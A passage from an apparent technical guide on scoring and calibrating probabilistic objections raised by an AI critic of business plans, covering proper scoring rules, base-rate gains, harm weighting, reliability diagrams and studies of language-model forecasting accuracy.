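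The basketball result is easier to interpret than the Metaculus one because the same model named the cruxes and made the forecasts, using the same scouting reports. On the Metaculus questions, a different model named the cruxes, and it had not seen the search results used in the forecasts. The vagueness of the cruxes explains some of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the gap below the baseline shrank by about a third, but only because the baseline fell.

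The experiment does not rule out that the factors a model names affect its forecast. If every forecast relied on the same belief about free throws, that belief could be decisive without ever appearing as a disagreement. Reber and colleagues also count all cruxes equally, however much each would move the forecast. They mention another benchmark, CruxBench, which scores a named crux by how far a prediction market moves when the answer becomes known. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking the moment at random. But CruxBench measures a crux's effect on the market's forecast, not on the model's.

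An evaluator can test this more directly by changing the factor in the plan and running the critic again. If the critic cites the 11-hour trial as the reason for its 70% probability of an overrun, the evaluator can give it the same plan with a 5-hour trial. The critic's probability varies somewhat from run to run, so the evaluator should run each version several times and compare the averages. If the average for the 5-hour version stays near 70%, the prediction did not depend on the trial's length, even though the critic reported that length correctly.

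## Scoring the probabilities attached to objections

On Monday morning the retailer learns whether the switch overran, and a week later it learns how many card payments failed. Suppose the critic gave B a 70% probability and C a 20% probability, and B happened but C did not. An evaluator can use a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades how close each probability came to the outcome, and combine the grades over many objections. A badly chosen rule rewards a critic for stating probabilities it doesn't believe, and even a good rule can reward it for raising objections that nobody needs.

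The calculations below assume that the retailer carries out the unchanged plan and that someone records the outcome, whatever the critic predicted.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let *p* be the probability that the critic gave to a problem, and let *o* be 1 if the problem occurred and 0 if it did not. The two most common scoring rules are:

- the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)²
- the *logarithmic score*, −ln *p* if the problem occurred and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not.

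Both are losses, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit.

| | B (happened) | C (did not happen) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's probability | 70% | 20% | |
| Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.357 | 0.223 | 0.290 |
| Base rate | 40% | 10% | |
| Brier loss | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.185 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.916 | 0.105 | 0.511 |

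A *skill score* compares the critic's mean loss with that of the base rates. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the base rates. Here the score is 1 − 0.065/0.185, or about 0.65. All of the critic's advantage comes from B, since the base rate did slightly better on C.

Published Brier scores sometimes use different scales. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for both possible outcomes and so gives scores twice those in the table. It also reverses the sign, so higher is better.

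### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is *proper* if stating its true belief maximizes a critic's expected score, and *strictly proper* if any other statement gives a lower expected score. The distinction matters because a rule that gave every forecast the same score would be proper but useless.

Suppose the critic believes that a problem has probability *q* and states *p*. Its expected Brier loss is

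*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The critic can't change the second term. The first is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the critic believes that B has a 70% chance, its expected loss is 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.25 if it states 90%.

The plain gap between *p* and the outcome looks like a reasonable alternative, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

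*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*.

This is a straight line in *p*, so the lowest point is always at one end. The critic does best to state 100% if it believes a problem is more likely than not, and 0% if it believes a problem is less likely than not. Stating 100% cuts the expected loss for B from 0.42 to 0.30, and stating 0% cuts it for C from 0.32 to 0.20. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the same fault with a fair die. If forecasters earn the probability they gave to the correct outcome, someone who gives a six a 5% chance averages a score of 0.80, while someone who gives the true chance of about 17% averages 0.72.

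There are infinitely many proper rules, and all of them have the same form. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by McCarthy and Savage, prove that apart from some technical conditions a rule is proper exactly when it can be written as

*S*(*p*, *o*) = *G*(*p*) + (*o* − *p*)*G*′(*p*),

where a higher *S* is better, *G* is a convex function (one whose graph never bends downwards) and *G*′ is its slope. A critic that believes *q* and states *p* expects to score *G*(*p*) + (*q* − *p*)*G*′(*p*). That is the height, at *q*, of the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so the critic can't expect more than *G*(*q*), which it gets by being honest. Setting *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) does the same for the logarithmic score.

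### Padding a review with trivial objections

A proper scoring rule gives the critic a reason to report honest probabilities for the objections it raises, but it doesn't control which objections it raises. Suppose the critic adds ten trivial objections, such as that a meteorite will hit the data centre, and gives each a probability of 1%. None of the predicted problems occurs. Each objection adds a loss of 0.0001, and the mean loss falls from 0.065 to 0.131/12, or about 0.011. The critic appears six times as accurate, although it has told the retailer nothing new.

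The same arithmetic discourages useful objections. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that a forecaster who wants a low mean Brier score should avoid any question whose answer is too uncertain, even if they know its exact probability. To lower a mean of 0.065, a critic should raise only problems it considers less than about 7% or more than about 93% likely, so it should have left out both B and C. B, at 70%, was certain to raise that mean, because its loss would be at least 0.09 whether or not the problem occurred.

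Sempere and Lawsen wrote about people competing on forecasting platforms, but the proof applies to any forecaster. If one critic habitually lists remote risks and another lists only serious ones, the first will get a better mean Brier score, even without deliberately exploiting the rule.

Padding affects the skill score much less. If the base rate for each trivial objection is also 1%, the skill score falls only from 0.649 to 0.647. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, because the outcome also affects the loss they divide by. If C were the only objection, dividing by the base rate's loss would make an error in a smooth week count 81 times as much as the same error in a bad week. A critic that believed failures had a 20% chance would then get its best expected skill score by stating about 0.3%. The incentive to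 misstate probabilities weakens as the number of independent predictions grows, so a skill score is a reasonable summary of a long record but a poor way to reward individual objections.

### Scoring the improvement on the base rate

A better remedy is to subtract instead of dividing. If *b* is the base rate, the critic's *gain* on an objection is

(*b* − *o*)² − (*p* − *o*)².

The critic gained 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27 on B and 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 on C, for a total of 0.24. An objection it doesn't raise earns zero, and so does a trivial objection stated at the base rate. The rule is still proper because the critic's stated probability doesn't affect the first term. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes prediction markets that work this way, scoring each forecast on how much it improves on the one before.

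Using the earlier expression for the expected loss, a critic that believes *q* and states *p* can expect a gain of (*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)². If it is honest, the second term vanishes and the expected gain is

(*q* − *b*)².

For B this is (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, and for C it is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01. The critic therefore improves on the base rate most where it has a good reason to depart from it, provided it is right about that reason. If the true chance of an overrun were 55%, halfway between 40% and 70%, the average gain on objections like B would be zero. Below 55%, the retailer would do better to ignore the critic and use the base rate.

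The evaluator should add up the gains, because averaging them brings back part of the problem. The expected gains on B and C average 0.05, and the critic could raise that to 0.09 by dropping C, even though C is informative. Sempere and Lawsen show that summing the scores removes the incentive to skip such questions. Averaging can also reward luck. When Metaculus tried ranking its forecasters by their average score against their peers, the top places went to people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. Metaculus now adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40.

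Totals have the opposite weakness, since a critic that reviews more plans has more chances to gain. Two critics should therefore review the same plans. A critic can also inflate its total by raising B in five wordings and gaining five times. Metaculus gives overlapping questions less weight in its tournaments. For plans, it is simpler to merge objections that the same event would settle.

### Who sets the base rate

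Subtracting the base rate only works if the base rate is reasonable. A critic that could choose it might claim that only 10% of comparable switches overrun, which would quadruple its expected gain on B from 0.09 to 0.36. An evaluator who used 50% for every problem would again reward padding, because each trivial objection would score almost 0.25 when nothing happened. Ten of them would add about 2.5, compared with 0.37 for B and C together.

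The gain also depends on which past switches count as comparable. Suppose 60% of switches whose last trial exceeded its time allowance went on to overrun. Measured against that group, the expected gain on B is only 0.01, because the base rate already reflects most of what the critic noticed. An evaluator can use the broad group to measure what the critic adds to general experience, or the narrow group to measure what it adds for someone who has already read the trial log. Someone independent of the critic should choose the group before seeing the critic's probability and use the same group for every critic.

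Many problems in plans have no useful track record. For these, the evaluator could ask several people who haven't seen the review for their own estimates and score the critic against those. The evaluator should average the estimates and use the result as *b*, so that a critic gains nothing by copying it. Averaging the people's Brier losses instead would reward copying. If two people estimate the chance of an overrun at 30% and 50%, a critic that states 40% beats their average loss by 0.01 whether or not the switch overruns. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this happens whenever the estimates differ.

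### Problems the critic never mentioned

A critic scores zero for any problem it doesn't mention, so it loses no points for overlooking a disaster. If the retailer penalized it whenever an unmentioned problem occurred, the critic could avoid every penalty by listing all conceivable problems at their base rates. It would lose no points for doing so, and the retailer would have to read the list.

A fairer method is for the evaluator to list possible problems before the critic sees the plan, then ask the critic for a probability for each. If the critic leaves one blank, the evaluator fills in the base rate. A critic that misses a problem then scores worse than one that predicted it. This doesn't help with problems that nobody thought to list, and planted flaws remain the better test for those.

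The evaluator could also subtract a fixed amount from the critic's score for each objection, to account for reading time. If that amount were 0.02, an objection would be worth raising only if (*q* − *b*)² exceeded 0.02. The critic would stop padding and would still have no reason to misstate its probabilities. However, it would raise B and drop C, which may be the objection the retailer most needs to hear.

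### Weighting by harm

So far, an objection about a hundred failed payments counts the same as one about a bankruptcy. The evaluator can multiply the gain on each objection by a weight that reflects the harm at stake. The rule stays proper as long as the evaluator fixes the weight in advance and applies it whether or not the problem occurs.

A weight that depends on the outcome changes the critic's incentives. Suppose the retailer multiplies the loss on C by 10 if the payments fail, on the grounds that the prediction has then turned out to matter, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A critic that believes in a 20% chance now minimises its expected loss by stating

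(10 × 0.2) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 71%.

If a board reviews its critic's warnings only after projects fail, the critic's best strategy is to predict disaster every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of this kind of selective scoring, using 10,000 draws of a random quantity. One forecaster knew everything predictable about each draw, while an "extremist" took the same forecasts and added 2.5 to all of them. Over all the draws, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

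Even a proper weighting may not help identify the better critic. In one group of simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests that used ordinary scores. The purpose of weighting is to make the total reflect what the decision-maker cares about. Because this mixes importance into a measure of accuracy, the evaluator should also report the unweighted total.

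### Rare disasters

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a problem is very unlikely. Suppose a data breach has a true chance of 1%, and a critic puts it at 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Under the Brier score, the error adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to the critic's expected loss. That is roughly 1/900 of the expected gain on B, so one good objection about an overrun would offset hundreds of such errors. Under the logarithmic score, the error adds 0.036, about a fifth of the expected gain on B under that score (0.184).

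Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it wants accurate forecasts of unlikely but consequential events. The drawback is that a single surprise can outweigh a long record. If a critic gives a problem a 0.1% probability and it happens, the loss is 6.9, about 19 times the critic's loss on B. If the critic gives 0%, the loss is infinite. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the scores finite but prevents a critic from distinguishing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

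For a plan with potentially ruinous risks, the logarithmic score is better, with limits set low enough to include the risks that matter. But it doesn't make up for a lack of data. If each of 100 independent plans has a 1% chance of disaster, there is a 37% chance that none of them suffers one, and a critic that put the risk at 0.01% will then score better than one that correctly put it at 1%.

### Building a score from the decision-maker's costs

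The decision-maker's own costs can determine the weights. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the problem exceeds *C*/*L*. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from this kind of choice. In the earlier example, running both providers side by side for a week costs the retailer £300,000 and prevents a loss of £2 million if the payments would otherwise fail, so the threshold is 15%.

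The evaluator can then score a probability by the money the retailer would waste by acting on it, compared with perfect foresight:

| | Payments would fail | Payments would not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer runs both providers | £0 | £300,000 |
| Retailer relies on the new provider | £1.7 million | £0 |

The £1.7 million is the £2 million loss minus the £300,000 cost of the precaution. The critic's 20% is above the threshold and the base rate of 10% is below it, so they lead to different decisions. The payments went through, so acting on the critic's probability would have wasted £300,000. But if 20% is the true chance, acting on it saves an average of 0.2 × £1.7 million − 0.8 × £300,000 = £100,000 per switch. The expected Brier gain of 0.01 does not show that C was worth this much.

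Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove that the same construction works for any decision. The evaluator works out the best decision for someone who believes the critic's stated probability, then scores the critic on how that decision turns out. The critic can't get a decision it considers better by misstating its belief, so the rule is proper.

However, the rule is not strictly proper. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a yes-or-no decision produces a score that depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. The critic would get the same score for 16% as for 99%. For a retailer that stood to lose only £1 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the critic's 20% would score no higher than the base rate.

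If the costs are uncertain, the evaluator can average the loss over a range of thresholds. The loss, as a fraction of *L*, equals half the Brier score when averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Weighting each threshold *c* by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) instead gives the logarithmic score. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 1%. The logarithmic score is so sensitive to rare disasters because it gives great weight to decisions where a precaution costs far less than the loss it could prevent.

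The Brier score averages evenly over all thresholds, and medical statisticians have objected that this includes thresholds no doctor would use when deciding, for example, whether to take a biopsy. Flores and colleagues discuss this objection and respond by averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. This can change which objections look valuable. If a precaution against an overrun cost between 5% and 20% of what the overrun would cost, the retailer should take it whether the probability of an overrun was 70% or the base rate of 40%. The critic's large improvement on B would then add nothing to its score, because it could not change the decision.

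An evaluator who can't settle on a range of thresholds can plot the loss at every threshold and see where one critic beats another. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis and Gneiting, 2023) recommends this plot, called a Murphy diagram, along with separate plots for calibration and discrimination. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single number.

The £100,000 saving comes from comparing decisions on paper, while the payments run under the unchanged plan. If the retailer actually ran both providers side by side because of C, there would be no outcome to score C against.

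## Measuring calibration

A mean Brier score over many objections measures how far a critic's probabilities were from the outcomes, but it doesn't distinguish poor calibration from poor discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a critic is well calibrated, about 70% of the problems it gives a 70% probability occur. *Discrimination* is how well a critic's probabilities separate the problems that occur from those that don't. If the probabilities are too high, an evaluator can correct them with arithmetic, but this can't fix a critic's inability to tell which problems will occur.

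### The reliability diagram

Suppose the retailer's critic has reviewed many plans, and evaluators have settled 100 of its predictions:

| Stated probability | Objections | Came true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 20% | 40 | 6 | 15% |

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis against how often the problems occurred on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal. Both of this critic's points lie below it, so the critic was too alarmist. Another critic might be too extreme, with problems occurring in 50% of the cases it gave 70% and in 35% of the cases it gave 20%. Lowering all of that critic's probabilities would increase its error at 20%.

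The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and frequency, weighted by the number of objections in each group. Here it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points. The ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so an evaluator should report the diagram alongside the ECE. The frequencies must come from plans that went ahead unchanged, because dropped plans can make a calibrated critic look miscalibrated, as the next section explains.

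### Splitting the Brier score

The critic's mean Brier score over the 100 objections is 0.226. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

For each group of objections, let *w* be its share of the total, *p* the stated probability and *f* the frequency. Let *m* be the frequency over all objections, which is 36% here.

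| Part | Formula | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | sum of *w*(*p* − *f*)² | 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.05² | 0.025 |
| Discrimination | sum of *w*(*f* − *m*)² | 0.6 × 0.14² + 0.4 × 0.21² | 0.0294 |
| Uncertainty | *m*(1 − *m*) | 0.36 × 0.64 | 0.2304 |

The total is 0.025 − 0.0294 + 0.2304 = 0.226. Forecasters usually call the first term "reliability" and the second "resolution". The name "reliability" is confusing because a high value is bad.

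The uncertainty part of the Brier score depends only on how often the predicted problems occur. It is 0.25 if half of them do and 0.09 if one in ten does, so a critic that pads its reviews with remote risks gets a better mean score.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) applies the split to a large set of language models' estimates of success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. For the leading models, the result was 0.006 − 0.040 + 0.163 = 0.129. Those models gained far more through discrimination (0.040) than they lost through miscalibration (0.006).

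### Calibrated but useless, and the reverse

A critic that gave all 100 objections a probability of 36% would have an ECE of zero, but it would have no discrimination, so the retailer would learn nothing about which objections to act on. Its Brier score would be 0.2304, only slightly worse than the real critic's 0.226, because the real critic's miscalibration cancels most of what it gains from discrimination. With its probabilities corrected to 50% and 15%, the real critic would score 0.201. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) points out that a lower ECE does not imply a lower Brier score.

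How much each fault costs depends on the decision. Suppose each predicted problem would cost the retailer one unit if it occurred, and a precaution would prevent it. The retailer takes the precaution whenever the stated probability exceeds the precaution's cost. Over the 100 objections, precautions and losses add up to:

| Probabilities the retailer uses | Precaution costs 0.3 units | Precaution costs 0.6 units |
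|---|---|---|
| 36% for everything | 30 | 36 |
| The critic's 70% and 20% | 24 | 42 |
| Corrected to 50% and 15% | 24 | 36 |

The critic's exaggeration does no harm when precautions are cheap, because 70% and 50% both justify a precaution. But if they are expensive, the exaggerated 70% leads the retailer to take 60 precautions that aren't worth their cost, and the retailer would have done better with a critic that always stated the base rate.

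Researchers often measure discrimination with the *AUROC*, the chance that a critic gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen problem that occurred than to a randomly chosen one that did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The retailer's critic scores 0.68, and correcting its probabilities would not change that score because their order would stay the same.

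A critic can achieve some discrimination using only base rates. For example, one that gave every overrun a probability of 40% and every payment failure 10% would separate the two kinds of problem fairly well without reading any plans. The evaluator should therefore calculate the discrimination that base rates alone achieve on the same objections, and credit the critic only with its improvement over that.

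In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had the opposite fault to the base-rate critic's. They asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly posed. The model then worked on the other 87 and settled 9.

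| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

On average, the model gave itself a 62% chance of success and succeeded 10% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.351. The paper does not break that score down, but its table implies roughly 0.267 for miscalibration, minus 0.010 for resolution, plus 0.093 for outcome uncertainty, so most of the loss was miscalibration. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.093.

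Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the ranking is uncertain, but it would have helped someone choose which conjectures to try first. Similarly, a retailer with time to investigate only five objections needs the critic to rank them correctly. A retailer deciding whether to spend £300,000 on a precaution also needs the probability to be accurate.

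The model chose its own conjectures, much as a critic chooses its own objections, so this test resembles a critic's task more closely than most forecasting tests do. But the model was predicting its own success at an unusually hard task. Khaitan and colleagues found that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. That error has no obvious equivalent when a critic estimates the chance of an overrun.

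### How many settled objections it takes

If *n* independent problems each have a true chance *p*, the share that occur will fall within about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of *p* in 95% of samples. With 50 settled objections near 70%, the margin is about 13 percentage points. Such a sample can expose a critic whose 70% means 50%, but not one whose 70% means 62%. A margin of 5 points requires about 320 settled objections. If a fifth of a critic's predictions are near 70%, that means settling about 1,600 in all.

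In the worked case, the critic gave 60 objections a 70% chance of coming true. If it were calibrated, between 58% and 82% of them would usually have come true. Only 50% did, which is strong evidence of exaggeration. The critic gave another 40 objections a 20% chance, so about 8 should have come true. The actual number was 6, and the difference could easily be chance.

Objections to the same plan also tend to be right or wrong together, since one late supplier can cause several of the predicted problems. Suppose the 50 objections come from 10 plans, five from each, and the outcomes within a plan have a correlation of 0.3. They carry about as much information as 23 independent objections, and the margin of error grows to 19 percentage points.

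Small samples also produce diagrams with large gaps by chance. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) includes a diagram of 178 settled contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market, sorted into 10 bins by price. In the bin with the largest gap, prices implied that 25% of the events would happen, but only 12% did. That bin held 33 contracts, and the gap was 1.7 standard errors. Even if the market were perfectly calibrated, at least one of the 10 bins would show a gap of 1.7 standard errors or more, in either direction, about 60% of the time. *Winning by Peeking* therefore concludes that 178 contracts are too few to establish a bias.

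The ECE has a related weakness, because random gaps in either direction increase it. A perfectly calibrated critic with the same 60 and 40 objections would still have an ECE of about 0.05 on average. If it spread its 100 objections evenly over 10 bins, the average would be about 0.10. An evaluator can allow for this by simulating outcomes as if the stated probabilities were right and checking how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one. *Scalable Delphi* used this method. When each estimate covered 40 tasks, chance alone could produce an ECE of about 4 percentage points, and no model's ECE exceeded what chance could explain. When each estimate covered 1,507 tasks, the limit was 0.6 points, and every model exceeded it, with ECEs of 2.1 to 4.5 points.

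A retailer with only 100 settled objections can still compare the total number of problems expected with the number that occurred. The critic's probabilities add up to 50 problems, and 36 occurred. Chance would explain a difference of about 9 either way, so the critic was too alarmist overall. This test can't detect overestimates at one end of the probability scale that cancel underestimates at the other.

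### Choosing the bins

The retailer's critic used only two probabilities, which made its predictions easy to group. Most critics use many different values, such as 63% and 68%. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which sorts predictions into bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each bin's mean probability with how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

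Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose 20 of the critic's 40 objections at 20% had come true instead of 6. Objections would then have come true 50% of the time, whatever probability the critic stated, and the ECE would be 0.24. In a single bin, however, the mean stated probability and the frequency would both be 50%, giving an ECE of zero. Narrow bins avoid this but contain few objections each. The top band in the conjecture study held just one.

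Two critics' ECEs are therefore comparable only if the evaluator used the same bins and similar numbers of objections. Bins with equal numbers of objections are less noisy at the extremes than bins of equal width. Another option is *isotonic regression*, which merges neighbouring probabilities until the frequency of accurate objections never falls as the stated probability rises. It may be simplest to have the critic choose from a short fixed list, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 70% and 90%. This loses some precision, but few critics have made enough objections for an evaluator to tell their 63% from their 68%.

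### Getting a probability from a model

The usual way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *FutureEval spring results* reproduces the prompt that Metaculus gives to dozens of models in its tournaments. Before stating a percentage, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. Metaculus runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. For objection B, the critic would have to describe a scenario in which the switch finishes on time, which it may not have considered when arguing for an overrun.

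Running the prompt several times reduces the random variation between answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, reports that 86% of the prize-winning bots in one 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, the best single bot trailed a team of professional forecasters by 4.5 points. Teams of 2 to 10 bots trailed by only about 2 points, but larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

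An evaluator can also ask the model the same yes-or-no question many times and calculate the share of yeses. That share measures how consistently the model answers, not how likely the problem is. A model that assigns a 70% probability to an overrun could reasonably answer "yes" every time, and the evaluator would record 100%.

A third source is the probability that a model assigns to each word it might write next. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) chose not to use these probabilities when they tested scientific predictions in *SciPredict*. The probabilities describe individual pieces of text, and the methods for combining them often fail to capture uncertainty about a whole claim. They are also unavailable for many commercial models.

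The evidence that any particular instruction improves calibration is weak. *AI forecasting in 2026* found a correlation of 0.38 between winning bots' scores and whether their makers calculated base rates explicitly. But this came from a survey of contestants who differed in many other ways. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers again in spring 2026, none of the 33 features it tested was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

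### Recalibration

Once the evaluator knows that the critic's 70% means about 50%, it can correct the next 70% before the retailer sees it. A common method, *Platt scaling*, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past predictions. It turns a stated probability *p* into a corrected probability *p*′:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = *a* + *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A negative *a* lowers all the probabilities, and a *b* below 1 pulls them towards 50%. In the worked case, *a* is about −0.66 and *b* about 0.78, which turns 70% into 50% and 20% into 15%. The formula also applies to probabilities that the critic hasn't used yet, so a stated 90% would become 74%.

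*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in an analysis of two quarterly tournaments. *FutureEval spring results* reports that bot makers still disagree about whether such corrections are worthwhile. A correction always looks good on the objections used to fit it. For example, the corrected 50% and 15% match the 100 old objections perfectly, including any chance variation in them. The evaluator should therefore fit *a* and *b* on earlier objections and test them on later ones. The evaluator should also refit them whenever the developer updates the critic.

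If a critic's probabilities don't distinguish objections that come true from those that don't, recalibration can't make them do so. For example, if half of the critic's objections came true whatever probability it stated, the best correction would replace every probability with 50%.

### How well AI systems forecast real events

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots at Metaculus. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points, which means they typically gave the actual outcome a probability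 about 22% higher than the bots did.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark, where several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The institute also lists this as a caveat.

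A more important caveat for evaluating critics is that ForecastBench supplies the current market price with some of its questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters tested scored worse on these questions than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it. A critic assessing the retailer's weekend switch will have no market price to use.

Models without such help do less well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. Four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on questions settled after a cutoff meant to keep the answers out of their training data. A constant forecast at the overall frequency scored about 0.216, so the models improved on it by only 11% to 15%. Newer models have since been released, but within the study the newer versions were no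 better than the older ones. One model scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, although there were only 34 geopolitics questions. A critic's record on software projects may likewise be a poor guide to how it will do on shop openings.

A critic can add information even if it is less accurate than the retailer's existing forecasts. On 4,974 questions in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best language model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, compared with 0.076 for a recalibrated external forecast. Combining language models with the external forecast improved on that forecast by about 3%.

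These comparisons measure overall accuracy. Studies that measure calibration separately disagree about the direction of the error. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel that found leading models overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. Other research from that year found that models hedge towards 50%. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four AI agents on forecasts of the tournament's 104 matches. The outcome each agent rated most likely happened more often than the agent had predicted. Their ECEs ranged from 0.068 to 0.116, and the agent with the lowest ECE had the worst Brier score.

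The World Cup figures are weak evidence about the agents. Favourites also did better than the betting odds implied, so the agents may have been underconfident only because the tournament had few upsets. With 104 matches spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.085 by chance. An evaluator therefore has no general rule for correcting an untested critic and has to measure the critic's error on the critic's own objections.

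Objections to plans differ from all these questions because they are conditional on the decision-maker carrying out the plan. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Results on ordinary questions therefore probably overstate how accurate a critic's predictions about plans will be. The experts Alexander spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed, which a retailer cannot do with its weekend switch.

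### Predicting how large an effect will be

Some objections predict an amount, such as how many hours the switch will overrun. The critic is calibrated on these if the overrun averages 10 hours across all the cases where it predicts 10 hours.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of this kind. Three AI models proposed changes to working programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs. The researchers asked for improvements half the time and for plausible changes that would backfire the other half. The same models then made the changes and measured the new scores. Five leading models predicted the new score for 269 of these changes, given the program, its current score and the proposed change. A prediction that the score will fall is in effect an objection to the change.

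To compare tasks, the researchers expressed every change in standard deviations of the actual changes on that task. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions as a function of the outcomes. *R*², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the predictions that the outcomes explain.

| Model | Direction right | *R*² | Slope of predictions on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
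| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Even the best model was sometimes badly wrong. One proposal greatly simplified the starting version of a dog-breed classifier. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Accuracy also varied by task, with *R*² for Opus 5.5 ranging from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on detecting toxic comments.

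Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates the size of the changes. For example, when the score rose by 2 standard deviations, the line for Opus 5.5 gives a predicted rise of about 1.2. But a calibrated predictor would also have a slope below 1, because every outcome depends partly on unpredictable factors, and many of the ideas that produced the largest improvements also had good luck. The predictor will underestimate those improvements, even if its predictions of any given size are right on average.

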